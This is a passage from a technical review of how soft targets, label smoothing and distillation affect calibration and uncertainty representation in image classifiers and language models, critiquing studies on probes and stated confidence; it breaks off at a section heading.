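| Hard targets, temperature scaling | 0.212 | 0.491 | 3.8% |
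| Label smoothing, a = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 | 7.7% |
| Label smoothing, a = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 | 20.1% |
| Vote shares | 0.136 | 0.643 | 9.8% |

Label smoothing achieved more than half the reduction in divergence without any extra votes, since softer predictions are closer to spread-out votes on average. But it did not improve the entropy correlation at any of the five strengths Kohli tried. With a = 0.5, the smoothed model matched the votes slightly better than the vote-trained model on the most ambiguous third of the pairs (0.143 against 0.167), but much worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Training on vote shares raised ECE from 3.6% to 9.8%, which is largely the problem Baan and colleagues describe.

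To check that the model had not just learned the habits of particular annotators, Kohli trained it on 80 people's judgements and tested it against the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 when the model was trained on vote shares and 0.425 when it was trained on hard targets. In the main comparison, a larger model, RoBERTa, improved even more, from 0.353 with hard targets to 0.615 with vote shares.

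These correlations are much higher than Singh and colleagues' 0.284 on the same dataset, but they don't show that soft targets improved the hidden states. DeBERTa had already learned similar tasks from other datasets, and it reached 0.487 even with hard targets. Training also changed the hidden states and the final layer together, so the gain from training on votes could have come from either. Fitting the same disagreement probe to both finished models, with their weights frozen, would separate these two explanations.

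Gheibi and Ghazizadeh obtained a similar ordering with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs. The entropy correlation, this time computed from ranks, was 0.391 when the network was trained on vote shares, 0.290 with majority labels, 0.250 with mixup and 0.212 with label smoothing. Mixup had the highest accuracy, at 88.2%, but its uncertainty matched people's less closely than that of the network trained on vote shares. When the researchers gave each photograph another photograph's votes, accuracy fell to 12%. This is a weak test of whether the spread of votes matters, because it also scrambled the correct answers. Exchanging votes only between photographs with the same majority label would be more informative.

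### Separating better labels from softer ones

Collecting many votes can change the label as well as soften the target. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects in a study of handwritten and artificially ambiguous digits. For each image, about six people answered yes, no or unsure to each of the ten digits, and the main version of the soft target counted an unsure answer as half a yes. They then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the human soft targets, with six seeds each. Comparing the results for the original and new majority labels shows the effect of correcting the labels, and comparing those for the majority labels and soft targets shows the effect of softening.

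On artificially ambiguous test images where people disagreed, correction raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the network, and softening raised it by a further 4.4 to 6.3 points. Where everyone agreed, correction added 9.0 to 14.8 points and softening added 4.0 to 7.1. On the handwritten digits, correction made little difference and softening added 0.9 to 4.9 points.

Training on human soft targets also brought the networks' probabilities closer to people's judgements. For the convolutional network LeNet, on ambiguous test images where people disagreed, the divergence between the two was 1.61 after training on the original targets, 0.91 with the new majority labels and 0.48 with the human soft targets. The original targets in this dataset were also soft, but they came from a model and matched people's judgements poorly.

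The study also compared each network's confidence late in training with the share of people who had been unsure about the image. In a network with two hidden layers, the rank correlation on the artificial digits was −0.72 with human soft targets, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the original targets. The human soft targets have some of this advantage because the unsure answers helped determine them. The divergence on test images is better evidence that the networks learned something general about ambiguity. All these measurements are of output probabilities, so they don't show how the hidden states changed.

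### Human votes and the hidden features

Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch (2022), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, looked inside networks trained on hard and soft targets. One dataset consisted of artificial pictures of coloured circles and ellipses, many of them intermediate in colour or shape, with exact soft targets calculated from the mixture. The other contained 7,240 images of mouse bone, which people sorted into three classes, with about 15 labels per image. On the bone images, soft targets raised accuracy from 62% to 69% and reduced the divergence from 0.79 to 0.23.

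The researchers then mapped the features from each network's pooling layer using t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. Even with hard targets, ambiguous bone images lay between the clusters of clear ones, but soft targets made the structure clearer and the transitions between classes better defined. In the artificial pictures, both kinds of target gave smooth transitions between colours, but hard targets split the intermediate shapes into more separate clusters.

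This fits the frozen-embedding result, since networks can represent ambiguity without training on soft targets. It also suggests that soft targets can organise that information better. But the evidence is visual, and t-SNE can distort distances and create apparent gaps. The researchers fitted no probe, and a tidier t-SNE map doesn't guarantee that a probe, especially a linear one, would score better.

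Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the penultimate-layer features of networks trained from different seeds, using a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.920 when the networks trained on randomly drawn votes and 0.887 when they trained on vote shares. The two methods had almost the same accuracy, calibration and entropy correlation, so networks with similarly good outputs can differ in how reproducible their features are. No one has tested whether they also differ in how readable their uncertainty is.

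Any effect on the features may depend on the amount of data. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) analyses how much labels reveal about which examples are similar, and predicts that soft targets produce much better representations than hard ones when there are very few examples, but similar ones when there are many. Its soft targets come from distances to a typical example of each class rather than human votes, so the prediction may not apply exactly to votes. If it does, experiments with a few thousand images or sentence pairs could overstate what human votes would add to a network trained on millions.

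## Smoothing and distillation in language models

Ordinary text already contains a spread of human answers, because people continue the same words in different ways. A language model learns from this spread by solving a classification problem at each position, with one class for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma 2). The token that comes next is a hard target. But when the same words recur with different continuations, the hard targets average out to the share of each continuation, just as votes drawn at random average out to the vote shares.

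### The next token and the truth

Suppose 30% of the training sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" wrongly continue with "Sydney". A perfectly calibrated next-token model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, although the fact is not in doubt. If someone asks what the capital is, a model might divide its probability among "Canberra", "The" and "It", which reflects uncertainty about wording, since each could begin a correct reply. Once a model has written "Syd", it will give "ney" a probability close to 1, but this is not evidence that the answer is right.

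Multiple-choice tests avoid much of this problem because the answer is a single letter, whose probability can serve as the model's confidence. Calibration on such a test still differs from calibration on the next token of ordinary text, and studies of language models report both.

### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and responses so that it follows instructions, tends to make models overconfident. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025) tested whether smoothing the targets for the response tokens prevents this. They tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with hard targets and with a smoothing strength of 0.1. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, after tuning on the Tulu 3 dataset.

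| Model | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and test, and accuracy never changed by more than about a point. Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 2B have identical figures on one of the tests after tuning on the Alpaca dataset, which looks like a copying error. The other results don't depend on these figures.

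The size of the improvement is surprising, because with a large vocabulary, smoothing barely changes the relative probabilities of plausible answers. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it adds 0.1/128,000, or less than one in a million, to each token's target. Suppose the correct probabilities for the letters A to D are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. Smoothing turns them into about 0.54, 0.27, 0.072 and 0.018, and almost all of the remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that aren't options. If the test compares only the four letters, as MMLU scoring usually does, a model that matched the smoothed targets would have almost exactly the same confidence as one that matched the original probabilities.

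The benefit must therefore come from training examples that the model doesn't fit in this ideal way. Once the probability of a labelled token rises above 0.9, the smoothed loss pushes it back down, which would restrain a model that is memorising its instruction data.

The same arithmetic suggests that smoothing harms uncertainty information less in a language model than in a ten-class image classifier. In the classifier, smoothing adds 0.01 to every class's target probability, which hides any difference between alternatives much less likely than that. In a language model, it hides only differences among tokens with probabilities around one in a million or lower.

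Smoothing raises log loss. A model that matched the smoothed targets would multiply the probability of every plausible token by 0.9, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss per token. In Müller and colleagues' translation model, smoothing worsened log loss but improved the translations, as measured by their overlap with human ones. Temperature scaling of the model trained on hard targets did not match that improvement.

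Lu and colleagues did not compare smoothing with temperature scaling of the hard-target models, which might have removed much of the overconfidence without retraining. They also measured only calibration, so their results don't show whether smoothing made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. In image classifiers, smoothing often improved calibration but made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

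### Small models with large vocabularies

Lu and colleagues tuned Llama 3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters on the same data, and their charts show that smoothing helped less as the models got smaller. They attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model can be.

If the last hidden state h has D entries, none larger than σₕ, its length is at most σₕ√D. If the final layer's weight matrix stretches any vector by at most a factor σ_C, the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C·σₕ. Among logit vectors of that length, the lowest entropy comes from one high logit with all the others equal. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the gap between them is then

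ρ√(DV/(V − 1))

which is almost exactly ρ√D. If γ is the exponential of minus this gap, the top probability can be no higher than 1/(1 + (V − 1)γ), and the entropy can be no lower than

log(1 + (V − 1)γ) + ργ√(DV(V − 1)) / (1 + (V − 1)γ)

Suppose the largest possible gap between the top logit and the others is 20 when the hidden size is 4,096. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the top probability can reach 0.9997. Halving the hidden size to 2,048 reduces the gap to 14.1 and the maximum top probability to 0.92. Doubling the vocabulary as well reduces that probability to 0.84. Smoothing only penalises high confidence, so it doesn't help a model that can't become overconfident.

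The mathematics is sound, but this limit probably does not explain the results. The example holds ρ fixed, whereas training can enlarge the weights and so compensate for a smaller hidden size. Gemma 2 2B is also a clear exception. With a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, the limit should have left it little room for overconfidence, yet it had the highest ECE of the three models in the table and gained the most from smoothing.

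Lu and colleagues attribute the exception to Gemma 2's soft cap, which compresses large logits into a fixed range. They argue that the cap lowers the minimum entropy and so allows overconfidence. But compressing the logits reduces the possible gap between them, which raises the minimum entropy by their own formula. A larger ρ in Gemma 2 would be a more natural explanation, and measuring ρ in each model would test it.

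### Does smoothing diversify the features?

Lu and colleagues also suggest, without measuring it, that smoothing improves calibration by making a model's features more diverse. They start from a theorem by Oh and colleagues, which bounds a classifier's calibration error on new kinds of data. The bound is tighter when the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix is larger, meaning no feature is close to a combination of the others. They show that smoothing is equivalent to finding the most probable output under a prior that favours uniform probabilities. Finally, they cite work in which most-probable estimates separate examples better.

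The last step is weak because the cited theory concerns how to divide data points into clusters under a particular statistical model. A most probable set of clusters differs from a most probable set of output probabilities, so it doesn't follow that smoothing a language model's targets spreads out its hidden states.

In the image experiments, smoothing usually pulled examples of the same class closer together, which suggests less diverse features. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, because its covariance covers all the examples together, and tight clusters can still give diverse features if their centres lie in many directions. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than hidden dimensions, so its class centres could span the whole space even if every cluster shrank to a point. In that case, an image classifier with ten classes could span only nine dimensions. Whether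 smoothing increases or reduces diversity in a language model is still unknown, but measuring the covariance of the hidden states in Lu and colleagues' tuned models could test this directly.

### Learning from a teacher's text

In language models, distillation can use the teacher's full probabilities for every token, the probabilities of only its most likely tokens, or text the teacher wrote. On average, text sampled from the teacher carries the same information as the full probabilities, even though it looks like a hard target.

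Suppose a teacher model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and divides the remaining 0.2 among all the others. Sampling from this distribution produces the first token half the time and the second a fifth of the time, so the average target is the teacher's distribution. The average loss and gradient therefore equal those of the soft target, as with randomly drawn human votes. This also holds at every later position, given the text so far, but not if engineers make the sampling less random, for example by always taking the most likely token.

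One sample per question may still be too few in practice. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small students on single answers that GPT-2 gave to biomedical questions. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei argue that a student trained on a single draw learns one kind of answer instead of the whole range. That can happen if the student memorises the draws, but one that generalises across similar questions should recover much of the range. In another experiment, they trained 20 students on identical teacher outputs. Those students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, a difference the researchers call negligible.

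Sampling five answers per question instead of one raised the R² between the teacher's variability and the student's from 0.071 to 0.138. However, a model fine-tuned without distillation reached 0.151, so the measure doesn't clearly isolate what a student inherits from its teacher.

### Keeping only the top tokens

Storing a teacher's full probabilities takes a great deal of space. For a trillion tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary, it would take 128 petabytes, according to Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. Engineers therefore often keep only the K most likely tokens at each position. Unlike sampling, this biases the target. If S is the total probability of the tokens kept, the gradient of the loss for the logit of token j is

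S·pⱼ − tⱼ

where p is the student's probability and t is the teacher's, or zero for a discarded token. Training stops when pⱼ = tⱼ/S. Keeping the top three tokens in the example gives S = 0.8, so the student learns 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and zero for everything else. This happens whether or not anyone rescales the stored probabilities to sum to 1.

Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect by training language models with 300 million parameters on web text, using a well-calibrated teacher ten times as large. The ECE in the table is for next-token predictions.

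| Training target | Loss per token | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 3 tokens | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full teacher distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Truncated soft targets can make a model much more overconfident than hard targets do. Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper elsewhere gives a different ECE for the hard-target model, 0.4%. The main result also held for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Its ECE was 4.7% with the top 12 tokens and 0.2% with either sampled tokens or the full distribution.

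The sampling method draws 50 tokens from the teacher at each position, with repeats allowed, and uses each token's share of the draws as its target probability. On average, these targets match the teacher's probabilities. For a model trained on the full distribution, the gradient from about 12 sampled tokens differed in direction from the full gradient by 4 degrees, compared with 58 degrees for the gradient from the 12 most likely tokens.

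The researchers also tried keeping the top 50 tokens and spreading the missing probability evenly over the vocabulary, as label smoothing does. This lowered the ECE from 2.2% to 0.4% but raised the loss from 2.80 to 2.85. Treating all the discarded tokens as one extra answer gave the same ECE with a lower loss of 2.77. The top token can evidently be well calibrated even when the probabilities for the rest are inaccurate.

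Temperature scaling may not fully repair the damage from truncation, because S, the total probability of the tokens kept, varies with the context. Suppose the teacher's top three probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 in one sentence, and 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 in another. Keeping only these three and renormalizing raises the top probability to 0.53 in the first sentence and 0.75 in the second. The student therefore learns to be more confident in the second sentence, although the teacher was less sure there, because most of the teacher's uncertainty was in the tail, which the target leaves out.

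### On-policy distillation

A student trained only on text written by people or a teacher model gets no training on the kinds of mistakes it will make itself. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, the teacher computes probabilities at each position of that response, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), where qₖ and pₖ are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to token k. This loss mainly penalises the student for assigning high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely.

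The teacher can be the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied how this affects stated confidence. Their models ended each response with an estimate of how likely it was to be right, and the loss covered this estimate along with the rest of the text. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with one such method, SDFT, and with the researchers' remedy.

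| Task and training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, original model | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7% |
| Science questions, SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.6% |
| Science questions, remedy | 50.0% | 38.2% | 26.6% |
| Tool use, original model | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4% |
| Tool use, SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.1% |
| Tool use, remedy | 70.6% | 69.9% | 22.8% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised accuracy more than it raised average confidence. This narrowed the gap between them, but the model was still severely overconfident. The gap also narrowed in all the other settings they report, which cover a second model and a second distillation method. These figures don't support their claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

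The proposed explanation for the student's overconfidence is that the teacher sees information the student won't have. Suppose a student can solve a problem 40% of the time, but the teacher, with the solution in view, would solve it 95% of the time. A confidence near 0.95 is reasonable for the teacher but far too high for the student. No rule based on the question alone can recover the teacher's confidence exactly, because that confidence also depends on the hidden information. If the information usually helps, the student will learn a target that is too high on average.

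This is a good reason why distillation fails to correct overconfidence, but it can't explain where the overconfidence came from, since the original models already had it.

The remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the confidence number. The student attempts each training question several times, and a program checks the answers. Eight attempts per question were enough. The share of correct answers becomes the confidence target, so three correct answers out of eight would give 0.375. The researchers write this number into both the student's response and the information the teacher sees, then distil as usual.

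The remedy reduced the ECE in all four pairings of model and task with SDFT and all four with the other method. Accuracy was similar to or higher than with ordinary distillation. On tool use, average confidence was within a percentage point of accuracy, but the ECE was still 22.8%, so overconfidence on some questions must have cancelled out underconfidence on others.

The remedy also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this was 0.085 after SDFT and 0.555 after the remedy. The measure counts ties as failures, so a model that always states the same confidence scores 0, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5. Much of the gain may therefore come from breaking ties. The target is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can teach the model which questions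 are hard but not which of its attempts went wrong.

On-policy distillation can work without giving the teacher extra information. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, based on how many of its claims a web search supported, and to favour the reliable steps in the final answer. They then distilled the same behaviour from a stronger teacher that saw only the question and the student's text so far. For Qwen3-4B, a score that combines the accuracy and number of factual claims rose from 60.6 to 63.2 after the first stage and to 66.1 after distillation. This suggests on-policy distillation can transfer useful judgements of reliability, but the score measures the final answers, not the calibration of the labels.

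### Tokens the student is already sure of

A common version of on-policy distillation saves computation by comparing the two models only on the token that the student actually wrote. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, found that it barely corrects a confident student. If the student gave that token probability q and the teacher gave it p, the gradient for the token's logit is

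(log q − log p)(1 − q)

The second factor shrinks toward zero as the student becomes more confident, even if the teacher disagrees. With a student probability of q = 0.95 and a teacher probability of p = 0.6, the gradient is 0.023. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.1, it is 0.77, although the two probabilities are closer together. In the main experiment, about 72% of the tokens had a student probability above 0.9, but they contributed about 2.4% of the total gradient.

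Cao and colleagues instead treat each token as a yes-or-no prediction and use a loss whose gradient is q − p. In the first example, the gradient is 0.35, about 15 times as large as before. Confident tokens then received 46.5% of the gradient. For Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 44.4% with the usual loss to 51.8%, and the gain was similar in three training runs. In three other pairings, the gain was 1 to 2 points. The gain in the main pairing persisted when the researchers scaled the new loss to give the same initial gradient size as the old one, so larger training steps don't explain it.

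The new loss also reduced the share of tokens above 0.9 more than any other method they tested. To measure confidence in whole answers, they sampled eight responses to each problem in a mathematics test and took the share that agreed with the most common answer. By that measure, the new loss gave higher accuracy and a lower ECE than the usual loss. So part of the overconfidence in distilled models may come from the form of the loss, even when the teacher has no privileged information.

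### Probes on language models

A brief literature search found no study that fits the same hidden-state probe to matched language models trained on hard, smoothed and distilled targets. All the results above concern output probabilities, stated confidence or agreement among answers.

In theory, full distillation should preserve what a probe can read. Unlike many image classifiers, a language model has far more possible outputs than hidden dimensions, so its logits normally determine its last hidden state almost completely. If a student matched all the teacher's logits up to a constant, its last hidden state would be a linear function of the teacher's, and a linear probe could recover the same information from either. A student with a smaller hidden state can't match every logit, so it must lose some information. This argument doesn't cover truncated targets, which replace the teacher's probabilities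 for the discarded tokens with zero.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is the closest experiment in method. It alters a language model to make it uncertain about easy questions, fits a linear probe to predict which ones the altered model gets right, and then applies the probe to the original model's hidden states on hard questions. Transferring a probe in this way could show whether smoothing or distillation changes how a model represents uncertainty. If a probe fitted to a hard-target model still worked on its smoothed counterpart, the direction it uses would have been preserved despite the change of targets.

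Probes can also do badly without any soft targets. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tried to predict how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of a better reference. This gap is the part of the uncertainty that a better model could remove. The predictors were the entropy of the model's output, the disagreement within an ensemble, and a linear probe on the hidden states. The table shows their R² on new text for the largest model in each of four families.

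| Model family | Entropy | Ensemble disagreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.265 | 0.351 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.127 | 0.273 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.096 | 0.536 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.116 | 0.347 | −1.591 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Overfitting may partly explain this, because the probe has thousands of weights to fit while each of the other predictors has two. A probe whose predictions are on the wrong scale can also have a negative R² and still rank contexts usefully. The target is next-token uncertainty, so these results don't rule out that a probe could predict well whether an answer is true.

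Lu and colleagues' tuned models would be a good starting point for a matched comparison, because the models in each pair share an original model and instruction data and differ mainly in smoothing. Their learning rates would also need to match, since the researchers chose the best one for each model. Comparing a probe for correctness on MMLU with the temperature-scaled probabilities of the four answer letters would then show whether smoothing changed the hidden states or only the confidence of the output.

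## Stated confidence and hidden-state confidence in language models

A language model computes the confidence it states from its hidden states. If that number separates right answers from wrong ones, the hidden states must contain the information needed to do so when the model writes the number, although a linear probe at one layer might not find it. Good calibration implies much less about the hidden states, since a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence. A model may also state its confidence poorly even if a probe can find its mistakes. Several studies from 2026 compared stated and hidden-state confidence in finished models.

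### The same ranking on a different scale

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The model answered each of 302 questions ten times, each time reasoning in writing, giving an answer and stating the probability that the answer was right. The researchers fitted a probe to layer 21 of 36 to predict which answers were right. The probe used how activations varied together across the text, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe on one token. They also fitted probes to two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

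| Model | Forecasts | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 3,020 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2,960 | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2,960 | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe ranked answers no better than the stated probability, so its whole advantage was calibration. Answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Using a record of past forecasts to replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 might remove most of the probe's advantage without changing the ranking. The study did not try this on forecasts. It compared raw stated probabilities with a probe fitted to outcomes, which is the unequal comparison that Platt scaling is meant to avoid.

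Another of the study's results suggests that the calibration came from the probe. Probes that took a weighted average of the same model's activations discriminated well but were persistently overconfident. If the hidden states already held a calibrated estimate, the method of combining them should matter less. The comparison also favoured the probe because the researchers chose it from 756 probes, one for each combination of layer, pooling method and point in the response, and justified their choice with charts of scores on the same 3,020 test forecasts.

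The probe still had a lower ECE than the stated probabilities on questions from new sources, but by a smaller margin. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on Sky Sports questions (28% lower) and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera questions (21% lower), compared with 53% lower on the original test. A correction fitted to the stated probabilities on the original questions might have carried over as well, but the study doesn't report one.

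In mathematics, the researchers did recalibrate stated confidence, using isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to accuracy. They tested 580 responses to competition problems from a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. With stated confidence also recalibrated, the probe lost its lead in calibration, with an ECE of 0.143 against 0.125 for stated confidence. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the response's token probabilities, the best alternative.

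The GLM models are better evidence that hidden states can hold information missing from stated confidence, because their probes also beat stated confidence on AUROC. Some of that lead came from drafts, since GLM-4.7-Flash often wrote its answer during its reasoning, where the probe could read it. On 423 responses without such a draft, the lead was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers excluded responses that had already mentioned a probability, and the lead was 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149).

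### Two directions almost at right angles

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) proposed a geometric explanation for why a model's stated confidence might miss information that a probe can find. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They had each model attempt each problem 50 times, using a prompt that did not mention confidence, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict the share of right answers. With a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem before making any attempt, and trained a second linear probe to predict that rating. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5 reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

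Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between these two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean they coincide and 0 that they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely its answer is to be right along one direction and computes its stated confidence from another.

The small cosine is weak evidence on its own. Two random directions in Qwen2.5 7B's 3,584-dimensional hidden state usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Orthogonal probes can also give identical outputs, for example when two activations always have the same value and each probe reads only one of them.

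To test this possibility, Miao and Ungar also found ten directions in the hidden states for stated confidence and ten for accuracy. Neither set explained more than 5.6% of the variance in the other quantity. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R². The two quantities seem to have little in common, at least in Qwen2.5.

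The angle between the two directions depends, though, on the prompt and on how the directions are found. Miao and Ungar also tried subtracting the average hidden state for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. With the prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine rose to 0.26 at layer 21. With a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63 at layer 15. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the assessment of confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The prompt's wording is a more likely cause.

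To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, they gave the model the same questions with 11 different instructions, most of which urged some degree of caution or confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings, then averaged these differences across questions. They then steered the model by adding multiples of the resulting vector to its hidden states while it wrote its rating. The table shows average stated confidence on mathematics problems at three steering strengths. The last two columns give the ECE before and after a procedure that sets the strength separately for each question.

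| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 65% | 99% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 45% | 86% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 66% | 93% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

A vector built from mathematics problems also worked on other subjects, to varying degrees. On trivia questions, going from the lowest to the highest steering strength raised Llama's average confidence from 6% to 77%, but Qwen's only from 53% to 64%. The vector clearly controls the confidence that the model states, but steering every question by the same amount doesn't make that confidence more informative. The procedure in the last column therefore uses the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly. Isotonic regression corrects the estimate, and the researchers pick the steering strength that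 usually makes the model state the corrected value.

The large drop in ECE follows from this design. The probe was fitted to right and wrong answers, and steering made the model output the probe's estimate, while the unsteered ratings did not use the probe. The experiment shows that researchers can make a model output a probe's estimate, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also did by fine-tuning. The experiment does not show whether the model already had its own estimate that it was failing to output.

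### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A signal can be easy to read and still be a poor predictor of what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models arithmetic problems divided into two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number that was one too large or ten times too large, and let the model continue. They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish these corrupted contexts from clean ones. They ran the experiment on four models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

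The probes reached AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. Measures based on token probabilities never exceeded 0.70, and the models' text contained almost no expressions of doubt. When a prompt required a confidence score, the scores fell at two extremes, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low scores.

The same probes could not predict which corrupted problems would end in failure, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues define failure as a wrong final answer to a problem that the model solved when the context was clean. A probe that gives nearly every corrupted context a high score can do little to distinguish the problems that the model fails from those it recovers from. But the researchers had trained the probes to detect corruption, and probes trained to predict failure might do better. Failures were also scarce because, without extended reasoning,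 the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and only those could count as failures.

The near-perfect detection is also less impressive than it looks, because the words and digits themselves must reveal much of the corruption. A probe on the average of the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already scored about 0.91 before any layer had processed the text. Probes tested on a kind of error missing from their training provide better evidence that the models computed something. These probes scored between 0.916 and 0.992 on numbers that were one too large, which look the most plausible.

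Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. In one method, the model rewrote the previous step whenever the probe flagged an error. This cut the share of flagged contexts from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but in Qwen2.5 3B it corrected 21 of 65 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong. In another, the model wrote four continuations and the probe selected the one it scored as least corrupted, which corrected four answers and made one correct answer wrong. With so few cases, these figures are rough. Still, if the state the probe detects directly caused wrong answers, removing it should have helped more reliably. The researchers claim only "decodability, not causation".

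### Using a probe to change a yes to a no

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had more success because they trained their intervention on the outcome they wanted. Their models answered a mathematics problem, then wrote yes or no to state whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B wrote yes for 97.5% of problems. A linear probe on the layer 18 hidden state just before the yes or no estimated the chance that a confident answer was wrong. If the estimate was at least 0.5, the method rescaled the outputs of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, in layers 19 to 22. The method learned one scaling factor for each of 128 heads, with a loss that pushed the stated confidence towards no for wrong answers and kept it at yes for right ones.

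In Qwen3-4B, intervening at the last token changed 82.2% of the unjustified yeses to no, along with 10.8% of the justified ones. ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117, and the AUROC of the probability of yes rose from 0.665 to 0.903. Intervening jointly at the five tokens before the last one lowered ECE further, to 0.092, and changed only 5.1% of the justified yeses, but it also changed fewer of the unjustified ones (63.3%). In Gemma3-4B, ECE fell less, from 0.263 to 0.169 with the last-token intervention and to 0.236 with the joint one.

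Simpler steering at the same layer, along the average difference between confident and unconfident wrong answers, had almost no effect. Layers 19 to 22 of Qwen3-4B could evidently use the information once training had connected them to it. But the probe and the scaling factors were both trained on correctness labels, so the higher AUROC doesn't mean that the original model had a judgement that its answers didn't reflect. Li and colleagues also don't compare their method with a short program that replaces yes with no whenever the probe's estimate passes 0.5. That program would use the same information without changing the attention heads.

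### Failed reporting or a prediction built by the probe

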